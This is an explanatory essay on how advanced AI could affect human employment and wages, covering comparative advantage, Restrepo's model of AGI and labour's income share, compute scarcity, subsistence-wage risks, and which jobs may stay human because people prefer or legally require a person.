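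We also can't extrapolate from the pace of change so far. Brookings finds that the mix of occupations has shifted about as fast since ChatGPT as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Both technologies took years to change how firms worked, so we would expect a slow start whether AI eventually replaces a few occupations or nearly all of them.

The age of the workers affected may be more informative. If AI can replace only knowledge that has been written down, the decline in employment should stay mostly among beginners, but if it is learning what people pick up on the job, the decline should spread to workers in their thirties and forties. The Stanford dashboard, last updated in October 2026, shows faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

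## Would people still have work if machines were better at everything?

Today's employers are choosing between AI and people who still do much of the job better. Even if machines become better at every task, including any new ones, employers might still hire people, because people already pay others to do things they could do better themselves. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary because typing would take time away from his deals.

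In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used the same reasoning to explain foreign trade. In his example, Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but both countries would gain if Portugal made the wine and England the cloth. Economists who expect people to keep working alongside better machines compare people to England and the machines to Portugal.

### Why the worse producer gets the work

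Suppose that a person and a unit of compute (which here includes any robot it needs) can each do one of two things in an hour:

| | Analyses | or hours of care |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1 |
| One unit of compute | 100 | 2 |

The machine is better than the person at both analysis and care. But an hour of care takes the machine half a unit of compute, which could have produced 50 analyses. Those 50 analyses are the opportunity cost. The person gives up only one analysis to provide an hour of care, so the person has a comparative advantage in care.

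A town with 100 hours of human time and 100 units of compute might want 100 hours of care. If machines provide the care, they use 50 units of compute. The other 50 units produce 5,000 analyses and the people produce 100, for a total of 5,100. If the people provide the care instead, the machines can produce 10,000 analyses, so the town gets almost twice as many analyses with the same amount of care.

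People's comparative advantage doesn't depend on how far ahead the machine is. If a machine could produce either a million analyses or 1,000 hours of care, it would give up 1,000 analyses for each hour of care, while a person would still give up only one. People would have no comparative advantage only if the machine outperformed them by exactly the same factor at everything.

### How much the carer can earn

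Each hour of care the person provides saves half a unit of compute. If a unit rents for $20, the carer can earn at most $10 an hour, because the price of machines caps wages. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms staffed by people and AI. It has a similar limit, because a worker with the AI's abilities saves a firm exactly the cost of one machine. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also ties wages to the opportunity cost of the compute that would replace the worker.

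The carer may earn much less than the $10 limit. A machine needs only a hundredth of a unit to write an analysis, so a person who writes analyses earns 20 cents an hour. If the town wants more care than its people can give, machines do the rest and carers can get the full $10. If it wants less, some people have to write analyses. They would take a caring job for 21 cents, so carers' pay falls to about 20 cents. Carers' pay therefore differs fiftyfold between the two cases, even though their comparative advantage is the same. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

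Better machines can raise or lower the limit on a carer's pay, depending on which task they improve at. An hour of human care saves half a unit of compute, which can produce 50 analyses. If machines become ten times better at analysis but no better at care, that half unit can produce 500 analyses, and the carer can earn ten times as much, measured in analyses, for the same work. If machines become ten times better only at care, an hour of human care saves just a twentieth of a unit, enough for five analyses.

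The carer's standard of living depends on how much the wage buys. If cheaper chips cut the price of a unit from $20 to $2, the most the carer can earn falls from $10 to $1. Machines may by then make most goods for a tenth of their old price, so $1 would buy as much of them as $10 used to. But some things, such as land, can't be mass-produced. If half of the carer's old $10 went on housing and its price hasn't changed, the same purchases now cost $5.50.

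### The cost of working with people

The town example also assumes that dividing work between people and machines takes no extra resources. If instructing a person, waiting for the result and checking it took half a unit of compute, an hour of human care would save no compute overall, and the carer wouldn't be worth using even at a wage of zero.

In a 2026 interview, Patel suggested that it will be hard to fit people into production designed for AI systems that think thousands of times faster. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, agreed. He reversed the O-ring argument, saying that a person who did the last tenth of a job could lower the speed or quality of the whole product. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* proves a related result for jobs done in a sequence of steps. Depending on the neighbouring steps, using AI for a step can be cheapest even if a person has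 the comparative advantage at it, however large that advantage is.

People could also be worth more than the compute they save if they made the machines around them more productive. In *Organizing Intelligence*, people who coordinate work well enough can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every field. In one simulation, these coordinators join AI teams and keep their jobs while other productive workers stop working, but even the coordinators' wages fall as AI improves.

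### Are workers like horses?

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but they still lost their jobs. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, through most of the age of steam, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). By 1960, farms had only about 3 million horses and mules.

A horse's work has to be worth more than the horse costs to keep. Smith points out that feed became cheaper, but that stables took up valuable urban land and horses took up people's time. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners could use that land and time more profitably. Leontief's comparison is therefore a counterexample to the idea that comparative advantage always protects a worker's livelihood.

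Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that people differ from horses in three ways. First, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI's lead over people varies widely between tasks, as in the care example. Second, people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Third, people own the AI and will spend some of the income from it on things that other people make.

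The second difference matters less if machines can do everything, because a robot can drive a tractor too. If a new tool doubles the care that both the person and the machine can give in an hour, the person still saves only half a unit of compute. The tool raises the carer's limit, measured in compute, only if it helps people more than machines. Tabarrok also admits that the first difference could shrink. In the worst case he describes, robots improve greatly while AI's intelligence stagnates. Fairly expensive robots of roughly human ability would then replace many workers without making society much richer.

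Albrecht agrees that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would lead employers to use only AI. But he doubts that it will be one, and asks what it would take for demand for human labour to reach zero. No dollar that anyone spent could pay a human anywhere in the supply chain, from the person who designed the product to the one who cleaned the factory. When machines make one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which may involve more human work. He gives an example in which AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and people receive at least 30 percent of what customers spend on the rest. Workers would then still get at least

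0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent

of all spending. In the interview with Patel, the labour share, or the part of national income paid to people for working, is put at about 60 percent today. The economy would have to grow about thirteenfold for 4.5 percent of it to equal workers' present pay.

The 15 and 30 percent are assumptions, so we can't use the calculation to predict whether human work will survive. Albrecht also cites as evidence that workers receive 67 percent of the value added in the American industries that buy the most software, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. But people in these industries could still do many things that software couldn't.

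Zero demand is also too strict a test, because workers could be in serious trouble long before demand for them reached zero. Farms still kept about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, after machines had taken over most of their work.

### Will compute stay scarce?

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. His case for good wages depends on compute being limited. In his example, a given amount of compute could provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor could provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less.

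But if anyone could add the same amount of compute for $50, a company would buy more and have AI do both jobs. An AI appointment would then cost about $50. If five human appointments are as good as one AI appointment, as Smith's figures imply, the human doctor could charge only about $10 per appointment.

Smith replies that this problem wouldn't arise however much compute there was. More AI makes society richer, and richer people want more from AI, so the value of compute in its best use would keep rising. That is possible, but only if people keep finding valuable new uses as fast as the supply grows. For most of the history of computing, they haven't found them fast enough to stop prices falling. Trammell told Patel that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, could be restated as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

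AI may have changed this, at least temporarily. Patel noted in the same interview that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although newer chips were much better. But by late 2026, suppliers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A few years of prices aren't enough to predict what compute will be worth when machines can do every job, but they give no reason to assume that it will always become more expensive.

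Smith also cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have changed little, he concludes that something specific to chipmaking limits the supply of compute. But each new generation of factories also makes more powerful chips, so compute has become cheaper despite the rising cost of factories. Machines that could do every job could also build chip factories.

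### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett argues that people could earn too little to buy food even though they would still have a comparative advantage in something.

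He uses a standard equation for what an economy produces:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. AGI adds to L, because each AI worker does what a human worker could. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aY/L.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI makes the workforce ten times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent, because each worker has far less equipment. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would cancel the loss. The danger in the next few decades therefore depends largely on whether AI workers multiply faster than everything they work with. Barnett thinks they could, since the world's compute routinely doubles every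 few years, while doubling America's railways would be an enormous task. But he also expects AGI to speed up construction and research, which is why he puts the 20-year risk at one in three rather than higher.

He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages will fall as AI workers multiply, because the supply of land and energy is fixed. With the numbers above, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would halve wages and raise land rents about 500-fold. Workers' ability to buy food would fall most, since growing it takes land.

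Before the Industrial Revolution, wages rarely stayed below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers. AI doesn't need food, so it could go on working for less than a person needs to survive. Suppose competition pushes the price of compute down to the rent on the land it uses, and one unit of compute running all year needs 100 square metres. If that unit could do a carer's 2,000 hours of yearly work in 1,000 hours, the carer could earn at most the rent on about 11 square metres. If it takes 1,000 square metres to feed someone, the carer can't live on that wage, whether land is cheap or expensive.

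A fixed supply of land or minerals could lower wages even if some tasks always needed people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and these fixed resources receive 10 percent of income. Wages peaked after about ten years. In a separate model, they found that automating research could make wages grow ever faster, but they didn't combine the two effects.

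Smith and Barnett agree on more than their titles suggest. Barnett expects AI workers to multiply until they compete with people for basic resources. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was AI taking so much land and energy that people had too little left, and he called for some limit on data centres. But he thinks the difficulty of making chips may keep compute scarce, and that governments would step in if it didn't.

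The economist Seth Benzell is more hopeful. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, he also worries that AI could use up the resources people need for their work, but he still gives a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. That leaves at most a 30 percent chance that wages will fall at all, including to below subsistence. Both his estimate and Barnett's are guesses, and we can't tell from economic theory alone which is closer.

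Low wages might not make people poor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer through investments and government payments, even as wages collapse. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, but they acknowledge that people who own almost nothing beforehand might starve. Comparative advantage would still leave those people with some useful task if involving them was worth the trouble, but the pay might not cover their food.

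## What would people earn if AI could do all essential work?

If machines become better than people at everything, a worker can earn at most what it would cost to use compute instead. Restrepo finds that how this limit changes as compute grows depends largely on which tasks an economy can grow without. In his model, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, but their share of national income shrinks towards zero.

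### Two premises and an equation

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. His first premise is that, for every task, some finite amount of compute, which again includes whatever physical work requires, will eventually be enough. That amount could be enormous, so the premise doesn't imply that anyone would find it worth paying for. Restrepo applies the premise even to work that seems to need a human touch. He doubts that many patients would insist on seeing a person if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. His second premise is that the total amount of compute will grow without limit.

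People, machines or both can do each task:

X = L + Q/α.

X is how much of the task gets done, L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. Suppose people spend 1,000 hours repairing an electricity grid, and replacing each hour takes 5 units of compute. If machines also use 20,000 units on repairs, the grid gets 1,000 + 20,000/5 = 5,000 hours' worth of repair. The first premise rules out tasks that no amount of compute could do, for which α would be infinite and machines would add nothing.

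### Why machines take over the essential work

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing research and delivering goods. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples. These lists are only illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people will need and want.

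Machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, although people may continue to work on it alongside them. Suppose that each hour of grid repair provides enough electricity for ten hours of other work, and that people do 1,000 hours of repairs while machines do everything else. Once machines are doing 10,000 hours of other work, more compute adds nothing unless somebody also repairs more of the grid. An extra hour of repair becomes so valuable that it is worth moving some compute into repairs. Ricardo's argument doesn't require people and machines to specialise in different tasks, because it allows a much larger partner to produce both goods.

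Supplementary work puts no such pressure on the economy. Suppose replacing a potter for an hour would take 30 units of compute, which could earn $120 elsewhere, while customers pay $15 for the pots made in that hour. The potter keeps the job because the compute would earn more elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a forecast for most human work, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that humans would keep doing much of today's work.

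### What a worker would earn

A person who does the same work as machines earns

W = A × α,

where A is the value of what one more unit of compute adds to output. If A is $4, the grid repairer earns 5 × $4 = $20 an hour. People who can do several of these tasks earn most from the one that takes machines the most compute, even if people find it easy. The potter's limit is $120 an hour. Pay could rise from $15 if people wanted more pots, but not past the point at which machines became worth using.

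As compute grows, A, the output from each extra unit of compute, settles at a constant level, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow. Better algorithms don't necessarily change this. If they halved the compute needed for every task, a worker would save half as much compute, but each unit would produce twice as much, so pay would stay the same.

Wages do rise in a version of the model in which AI also does scientific research, because new technology makes both people and compute more productive. Suppose compute grows by 20 percent a year and Restrepo's measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find is 2. Technology then improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent, and it follows from his equations that wages grow by 10 percent. So wages stagnate only if technology stops improving, but labour's share of income shrinks in both cases.

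### How small could labour's share become?

Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, the labour share can be no higher than

H / (Q + H),

where Q is now all the compute in the economy and H is the compute it would take to replace everybody. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. For 8 billion people, H is therefore between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. When he wrote the paper in 2025, he put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. The human total was 80,000 to 8 million times larger.

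If machine compute doubled every year, it would match the human total after 16 to 23 years. Restrepo's figures for 1980 to 2007 imply slower growth, with a doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace it would take 44 to 62 years. Workers would receive at most half of all income when the two totals are equal, and at most 0.1 percent after ten more doublings. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would leave workers with less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

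These dates depend heavily on the assumption that replacing a worker takes as much computing power as a human brain. If AI could do the same work with a thousandth of that power, machines would catch up ten doublings sooner. The formula also doesn't apply to today's economy, because machines can't yet do all bottleneck work. It would give a labour share of over 99.99 percent, while the actual share is about 60 percent.

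A tiny share of output doesn't have to mean low pay for workers if output grows enough. If output were 600 times today's level, 0.1 percent of it would equal what workers earn now. But human work would matter very little to the economy. Restrepo points out that in his model "we would not be missed" if we stopped working, whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped today.

### Why total wages might not fall

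Restrepo argues that total wages can't be lower with AGI than they were before it. Suppose 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills produced $50 million a year before AGI, and AGI reduced their combined pay to $40 million. They could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to, and produce $50 million again. In a competitive economy, workers' pay equals what they add to output, so the rest of the economy would lose only $40 million of output when they left, and total output would rise by $10 million. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so no such gain is possible, and the workers' combined pay must be at least $50 million.

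The argument assumes that human skill and compute are the only scarce resources. But people in the zone would also need land, metals and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, combined income from wages and land would be no lower than before. That wouldn't help a tenant whose wages fell while the landlord's rents rose. The guarantee also covers only the total, so some workers could lose most of their pay if others gained more.

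In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers will benefit. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already benefit from many machines, so they could still lose from a move to full automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that pay would continue to reflect what workers add to output if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

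Total pay could change little even as some workers gain a lot and others lose a lot. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030, without estimating how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, total pay is about 1 percent lower than without AI, since 1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99. But wages in office, sales, professional and management jobs are 11.5 percent lower, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher.

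### Gradual or sudden losses

How suddenly wages change depends on whether compute or software is limiting AI. Suppose AI companies know how to automate a task but have too little compute to make it worthwhile. As compute grows, machines take over the tasks that need the least of it first, and total wages keep rising. In the affected jobs, pay falls gradually while people move to their remaining tasks, then recovers until machines take over another task.

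If compute is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, employers adopt AI as soon as it can do the task. Until then, grid repairers might earn $80 an hour, because the economy badly needs their work and nothing else can do it. Once AI can do repairs, their pay drops at once to the value of the compute they save, provided repair was the last of their tasks that machines couldn't do. If an hour of their work saves five units of compute and a unit is still worth $4, they earn $20 an hour.

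Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the sudden version, because AI's abilities have advanced in leaps. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, in which a lack of compute delays the automation of some tasks and AI's lack of ability delays others.

They also question whether compute will continue to grow so quickly. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Progress in the parallel chips that AI uses has lasted longer, but these chips face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, though they have limits too. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If compute stopped growing, labour's share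 of income would stop falling. If that happened when machines had only matched the total computing power of humans, people could continue to receive as much as half of all income.

### What if robots lag far behind?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the first premise so that some essential physical tasks can't be done with any amount of compute. Labour's share of income then settles above zero. If physical and cognitive work are equally important, people who do the physical work keep receiving half of all income however much compute grows.

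Bara also gives an example in which physical work can be automated but needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines start to take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Labour's share of income is about half in the 80 years between, then starts falling towards zero.

The dates mean little, because the example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people. With 500 million workers, both dates would be about 35 years later. The 80-year gap doesn't depend on the number of workers, but it would shrink to 23 years if compute doubled annually. That would still be half a career for someone who chose physical work. The physical case for full automation makes a permanent gap harder to defend.

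### The difference between 99 and 100 percent

If people remained necessary for even a small part of essential work, their wages could be far higher than if machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh show this with a model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and one unit of machinery does as much of any automatable task as one worker. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. When machinery is scarce, people still do some of those tasks themselves, and a worker earns only what a unit of machinery adds to output, A. Wages rise above A when there are more than

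Φ / (1 − Φ)

units of machinery per worker. People then do only the tasks that machines can't, and their pay rises as more machinery becomes available. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and Suh assume in their simulations, it can approach but never exceed A/(1 − Φ)².

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machinery per worker above which wages exceed A | Upper limit on wages |
|---|---|---|
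| 50% | 1 unit | 4A |
| 90% | 9 units | 100A |
| 99% | 99 units | 10,000A |
| 100% | No amount is enough | A |

Up to 99 percent, more automation raises the limit because the few tasks that still need people constrain total output. At 100 percent, no tasks need people, so a worker is worth no more than one unit of machinery. The middle column shows why wages can collapse before 100 percent. If AI takes over 99 percent of tasks before there are 99 units of machinery per worker, people are no longer scarce and earn only A.

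Korinek and Suh simulate how wages would change under several paths of automation. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages continue to rise much as they have over the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but can never do some others. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough machinery to make people scarce again.

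Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) produces a similar contrast. It links investment in compute to the tasks AI can do, and those tasks to economic growth, which pays for more investment. According to 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, wages in the model rise about tenfold under the default settings, then plunge in the late 2030s as AI takes over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for 1 percent of tasks, wages rise indefinitely.

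Epoch AI advises against reading the model's results, such as the late 2030s date, as precise predictions, partly because the model immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI. It also assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots. The tenfold rise would reach everyone only if everyone could do the remaining work. If the last 1 percent were surgery, a few surgeons could become extremely rich while former accountants competed with machines. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), covers only two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

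It also matters which 1 percent is left. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But they point out that output could grow without limit even if AI could do only the tasks needed for growth. If sport isn't one of those tasks, keeping it human won't make wages rise forever. In slides for the paper, Restrepo adds that even if everyone valued some form of art infinitely, growing wages would go only to a few performers. Even if people always had a role in essential work, a fixed supply of land or minerals could still bring wages down.

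### Who would buy what the machines make?

Korinek and Juelfs point out that wages are only one source of spending, so companies could still have customers even if they employed nobody. Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year and wages fall from $60 trillion to $6 trillion. The other $94 trillion goes mainly to the owners of compute, land and companies, who can spend it on themselves or invest it in more machines. In Epoch AI's model, investment in compute alone may exceed 10 percent of world output.

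Companies would produce different things, however, because they would be selling to different people. If parents lost their wages and had no other income, a factory that made cheap school shoes might close while a company that built data centres expanded.

A lack of customers could be a serious problem for a few years. If millions of people lost their pay at once, and the owners of AI saved their extra income without investing it, sales would fall and companies would lay off more people. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect, so unemployment on their most extreme path could be higher than they estimate.

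Companies' need for customers doesn't protect anyone's job, though. If a shoe company pays $40,000 a year to a worker it doesn't need, it gets back only what that worker spends on its shoes. Companies might all sell more if they all kept paying people, but each would save money by leaving that to the others.

A government could use taxes to replace the lost wages. If output grew tenfold, 6 percent of it would equal everything people earn from work today. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. But if the owners of AI gained the political power that Thompson and colleagues fear, they could use it to block such payments.

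## Which jobs might stay human because people want a human?

In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute limits what a worker can earn, because customers care only about the result. Real customers sometimes also care who produces it. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any person, yet people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs. A stronger program doesn't replace a professional player, because the audience is paying to see what a person can do.

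### Preferences and moral objections

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would be left if machines did everything more productively than people. Besides comparative advantage, he describes two limits on automation: preference limits, where customers would rather have a person do the work, and moral limits, where people believe a person ought to do it even if a machine would get better results.

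Live performers, chess players and some carers benefit because people want a human in those roles. A dying patient may want somebody who feels for them, and Susskind thinks machines can now recognise emotions but don't feel them. He also warns that professionals overestimate how much of their work depends on empathy. People who visit a friendly accountant may mainly want a correct tax return, and many have switched to software.

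Some people object to AI judges on moral grounds, because they believe that only a human can take responsibility for sending someone to prison or that a defendant deserves to be judged by a fellow human. Voters may also want a fellow human to represent them, even if an AI would write better laws. Clergy may stay human both because a grieving parishioner may want comfort from someone who has also lost people and because a church may teach that no machine can give a sacrament.

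Susskind doesn't expect all these limits to last. Patients who prefer a human doctor may change their minds if AI becomes much better at diagnosis, and people might even develop a taste for art made by machines. A moral objection is more durable if it doesn't depend on results. People who want human judges because they explain their decisions well lose that reason once machines explain theirs better, but people who believe that only a person may punish another person still have a reason to object to machine judges.

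### The relational sector

Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *What will be scarce?* that work people want a human to do could employ a large part of the population. The "relational sector" is his term for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. He expects spending to move there as AI makes other things cheap.

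Something similar happened with food. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Suppose a family spends $30,000 a year on things that AI can make and $10,000 on childcare, lessons and restaurant meals. If AI halves the price of the things it can make, the family saves $15,000 and could increase its spending on the human services from $10,000 to $25,000.

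Imas is thinking of nurses, teachers and baristas more than artists. He told Patel that a doctor might leave insurance forms and calls to drug companies to AI and keep only the work of explaining the diagnosis and offering support in person. He would count the job as relational if patients would pay extra for that part. Other jobs have no such part, and in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, he gave factory workers and truck drivers as examples of people whose jobs may disappear.

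His evidence from spending is weaker than it looks. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is larger for dining out, entertainment and education. But a rich family that pays for a private school today can't choose an equally good one without human teachers, so its spending shows that it wants education but may not show that it wants a human to provide it.

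### How much extra would people pay for a human?

A preference protects a job only if it is strong enough. Let p be the price of a machine's service, v the extra amount a customer would pay to have a person, and q the extra amount the machine's service is worth because it is better. The most a person can charge is then

p + v − q.

If an AI lesson costs $1 and a parent would pay $30 extra for a human tutor who is just as good, the tutor can charge up to $31. If the AI improves until its teaching is worth $25 more to the parent than the tutor's, the limit falls to $6. If the difference reaches $40, the parent wouldn't take the human lesson even if it were free.

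Imas traces part of v to people's desire for things others can't have. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) offered 118 people a custom T-shirt and asked for the most they would pay. In some sessions, a die roll first excluded between one and three people from buying. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others. In a second experiment, 274 people bid in auctions for a single shirt. Excluding people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, although fewer rivals would normally mean lower bids. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters excluded those who wanted the shirt least, which suggests people enjoy having what others want and can't get.

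These experiments didn't compare human and machine makers, but Imas did so in later work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Making a print the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made the picture and by 21 percent if AI had. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as reproducible, whatever the seller promises. The 21 percent is uncertain, though, because he gives no sample size and he told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints. The study is also weak evidence of what people would pay for a human nurse, since it measured the premium for owning the only copy of a picture.

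Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the preference for human makers more directly, with 1,025 people and real payments. Some participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. AI both designed and coded the other games. Buyers stated the most they would pay to play each game for at least a minute. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those with a human designer. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI, though they had expected to beat it.

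Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, which is an estimate of q. Buyers who did know still offered 6.0 cents more, so v was about 0.8 cents, too little to distinguish from zero. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a "human-made" label would save ordinary jobs in digital design. It is weaker evidence about care or teaching, because the buyers never met the designers, played for about a minute, and knew that AI had written the code either way. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that their results may not apply to markets with stars, such as music, or to sellers whom buyers know personally.

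People also say they care more about having a human do the work than their spending suggests. In an experiment with 654 people, described in Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), readers who knew that a story was by AI found it less authentic and evocative, and 40 percent of participants said they would pay less for such a story. But Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that knowing this did not change how much of their own earnings readers would give up to read the ending.

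Art is the best case for people paying more for human work. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports a study in which consumers valued human work more. In a gallery survey described by Holland & Knight (2026), collectors had asked only 15 percent of galleries about AI art, and even those collectors often didn't buy any. But gallery buyers are often paying for a particular artist's name, and few workers have a name that people will pay for.

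### Weddings and chatbots

A price difference can easily outweigh a preference for human work. Many couples would enjoy a live band at their wedding but dance to recorded music. If a couple would pay $1,000 extra for live musicians but the band costs $4,000 more than a playlist, they won't hire the band, even though they prefer live music.

Similarly, some people who would rather talk to a therapist confide in a chatbot because they can't afford therapy or face a three-month wait for it. This doesn't prove that they don't care about human contact, since their only alternative is to talk to nobody. To find out which such people prefer, we would have to offer them both at the same price and at the same hour. But if AI makes most things cheap while therapists' time stays scarce, the price difference will grow, and more people will face the choice that couples face with the band.

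### Can buyers tell who made something?

A preference for human work helps sellers only if buyers can recognise that work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to credit a picture to a human if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent of favourites were by AI. The buyers in the games experiment couldn't tell human work from AI work at all.

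Knowing an artist's work well may not help people much in telling it from AI's. According to *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, the novelist Vauhini Vara sent two passages of her own and two by AI to seven readers who knew her work intimately. None identified more than half of the passages correctly.

Sellers of AI work therefore have a reason to pass it off as human, and honest artists need proof of origin that buyers trust. Online counsellors may already have the same problem, but hairdressers and nurses don't, at least until robots look and feel like people.

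### Laws that require a person

Laws can keep people in jobs whether or not customers want them there. Licensing laws limit who may do the work. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids companies to offer AI therapy and licensed therapists to let AI make treatment decisions, though therapists may use it for paperwork. Other laws give people a right to a human decision. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they can still ask for a human to intervene.

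Liability can also keep humans in jobs, though less directly. If courts hold a hospital responsible for its AI's mistakes, the hospital may pay a doctor to check the results. That reason for employing a doctor disappears once an insurer will cover the mistakes for less than the doctor costs.

A law that requires a human decision may save very few jobs. Suppose a bank has 30 loan officers who each decide eight applications a day, one an hour. If AI prepares every case and an officer needs only two minutes to approve it, one officer can decide all 240. A person still makes every decision, but the other 29 officers have lost their jobs, and the one who remains probably can't exercise much judgement in two minutes.

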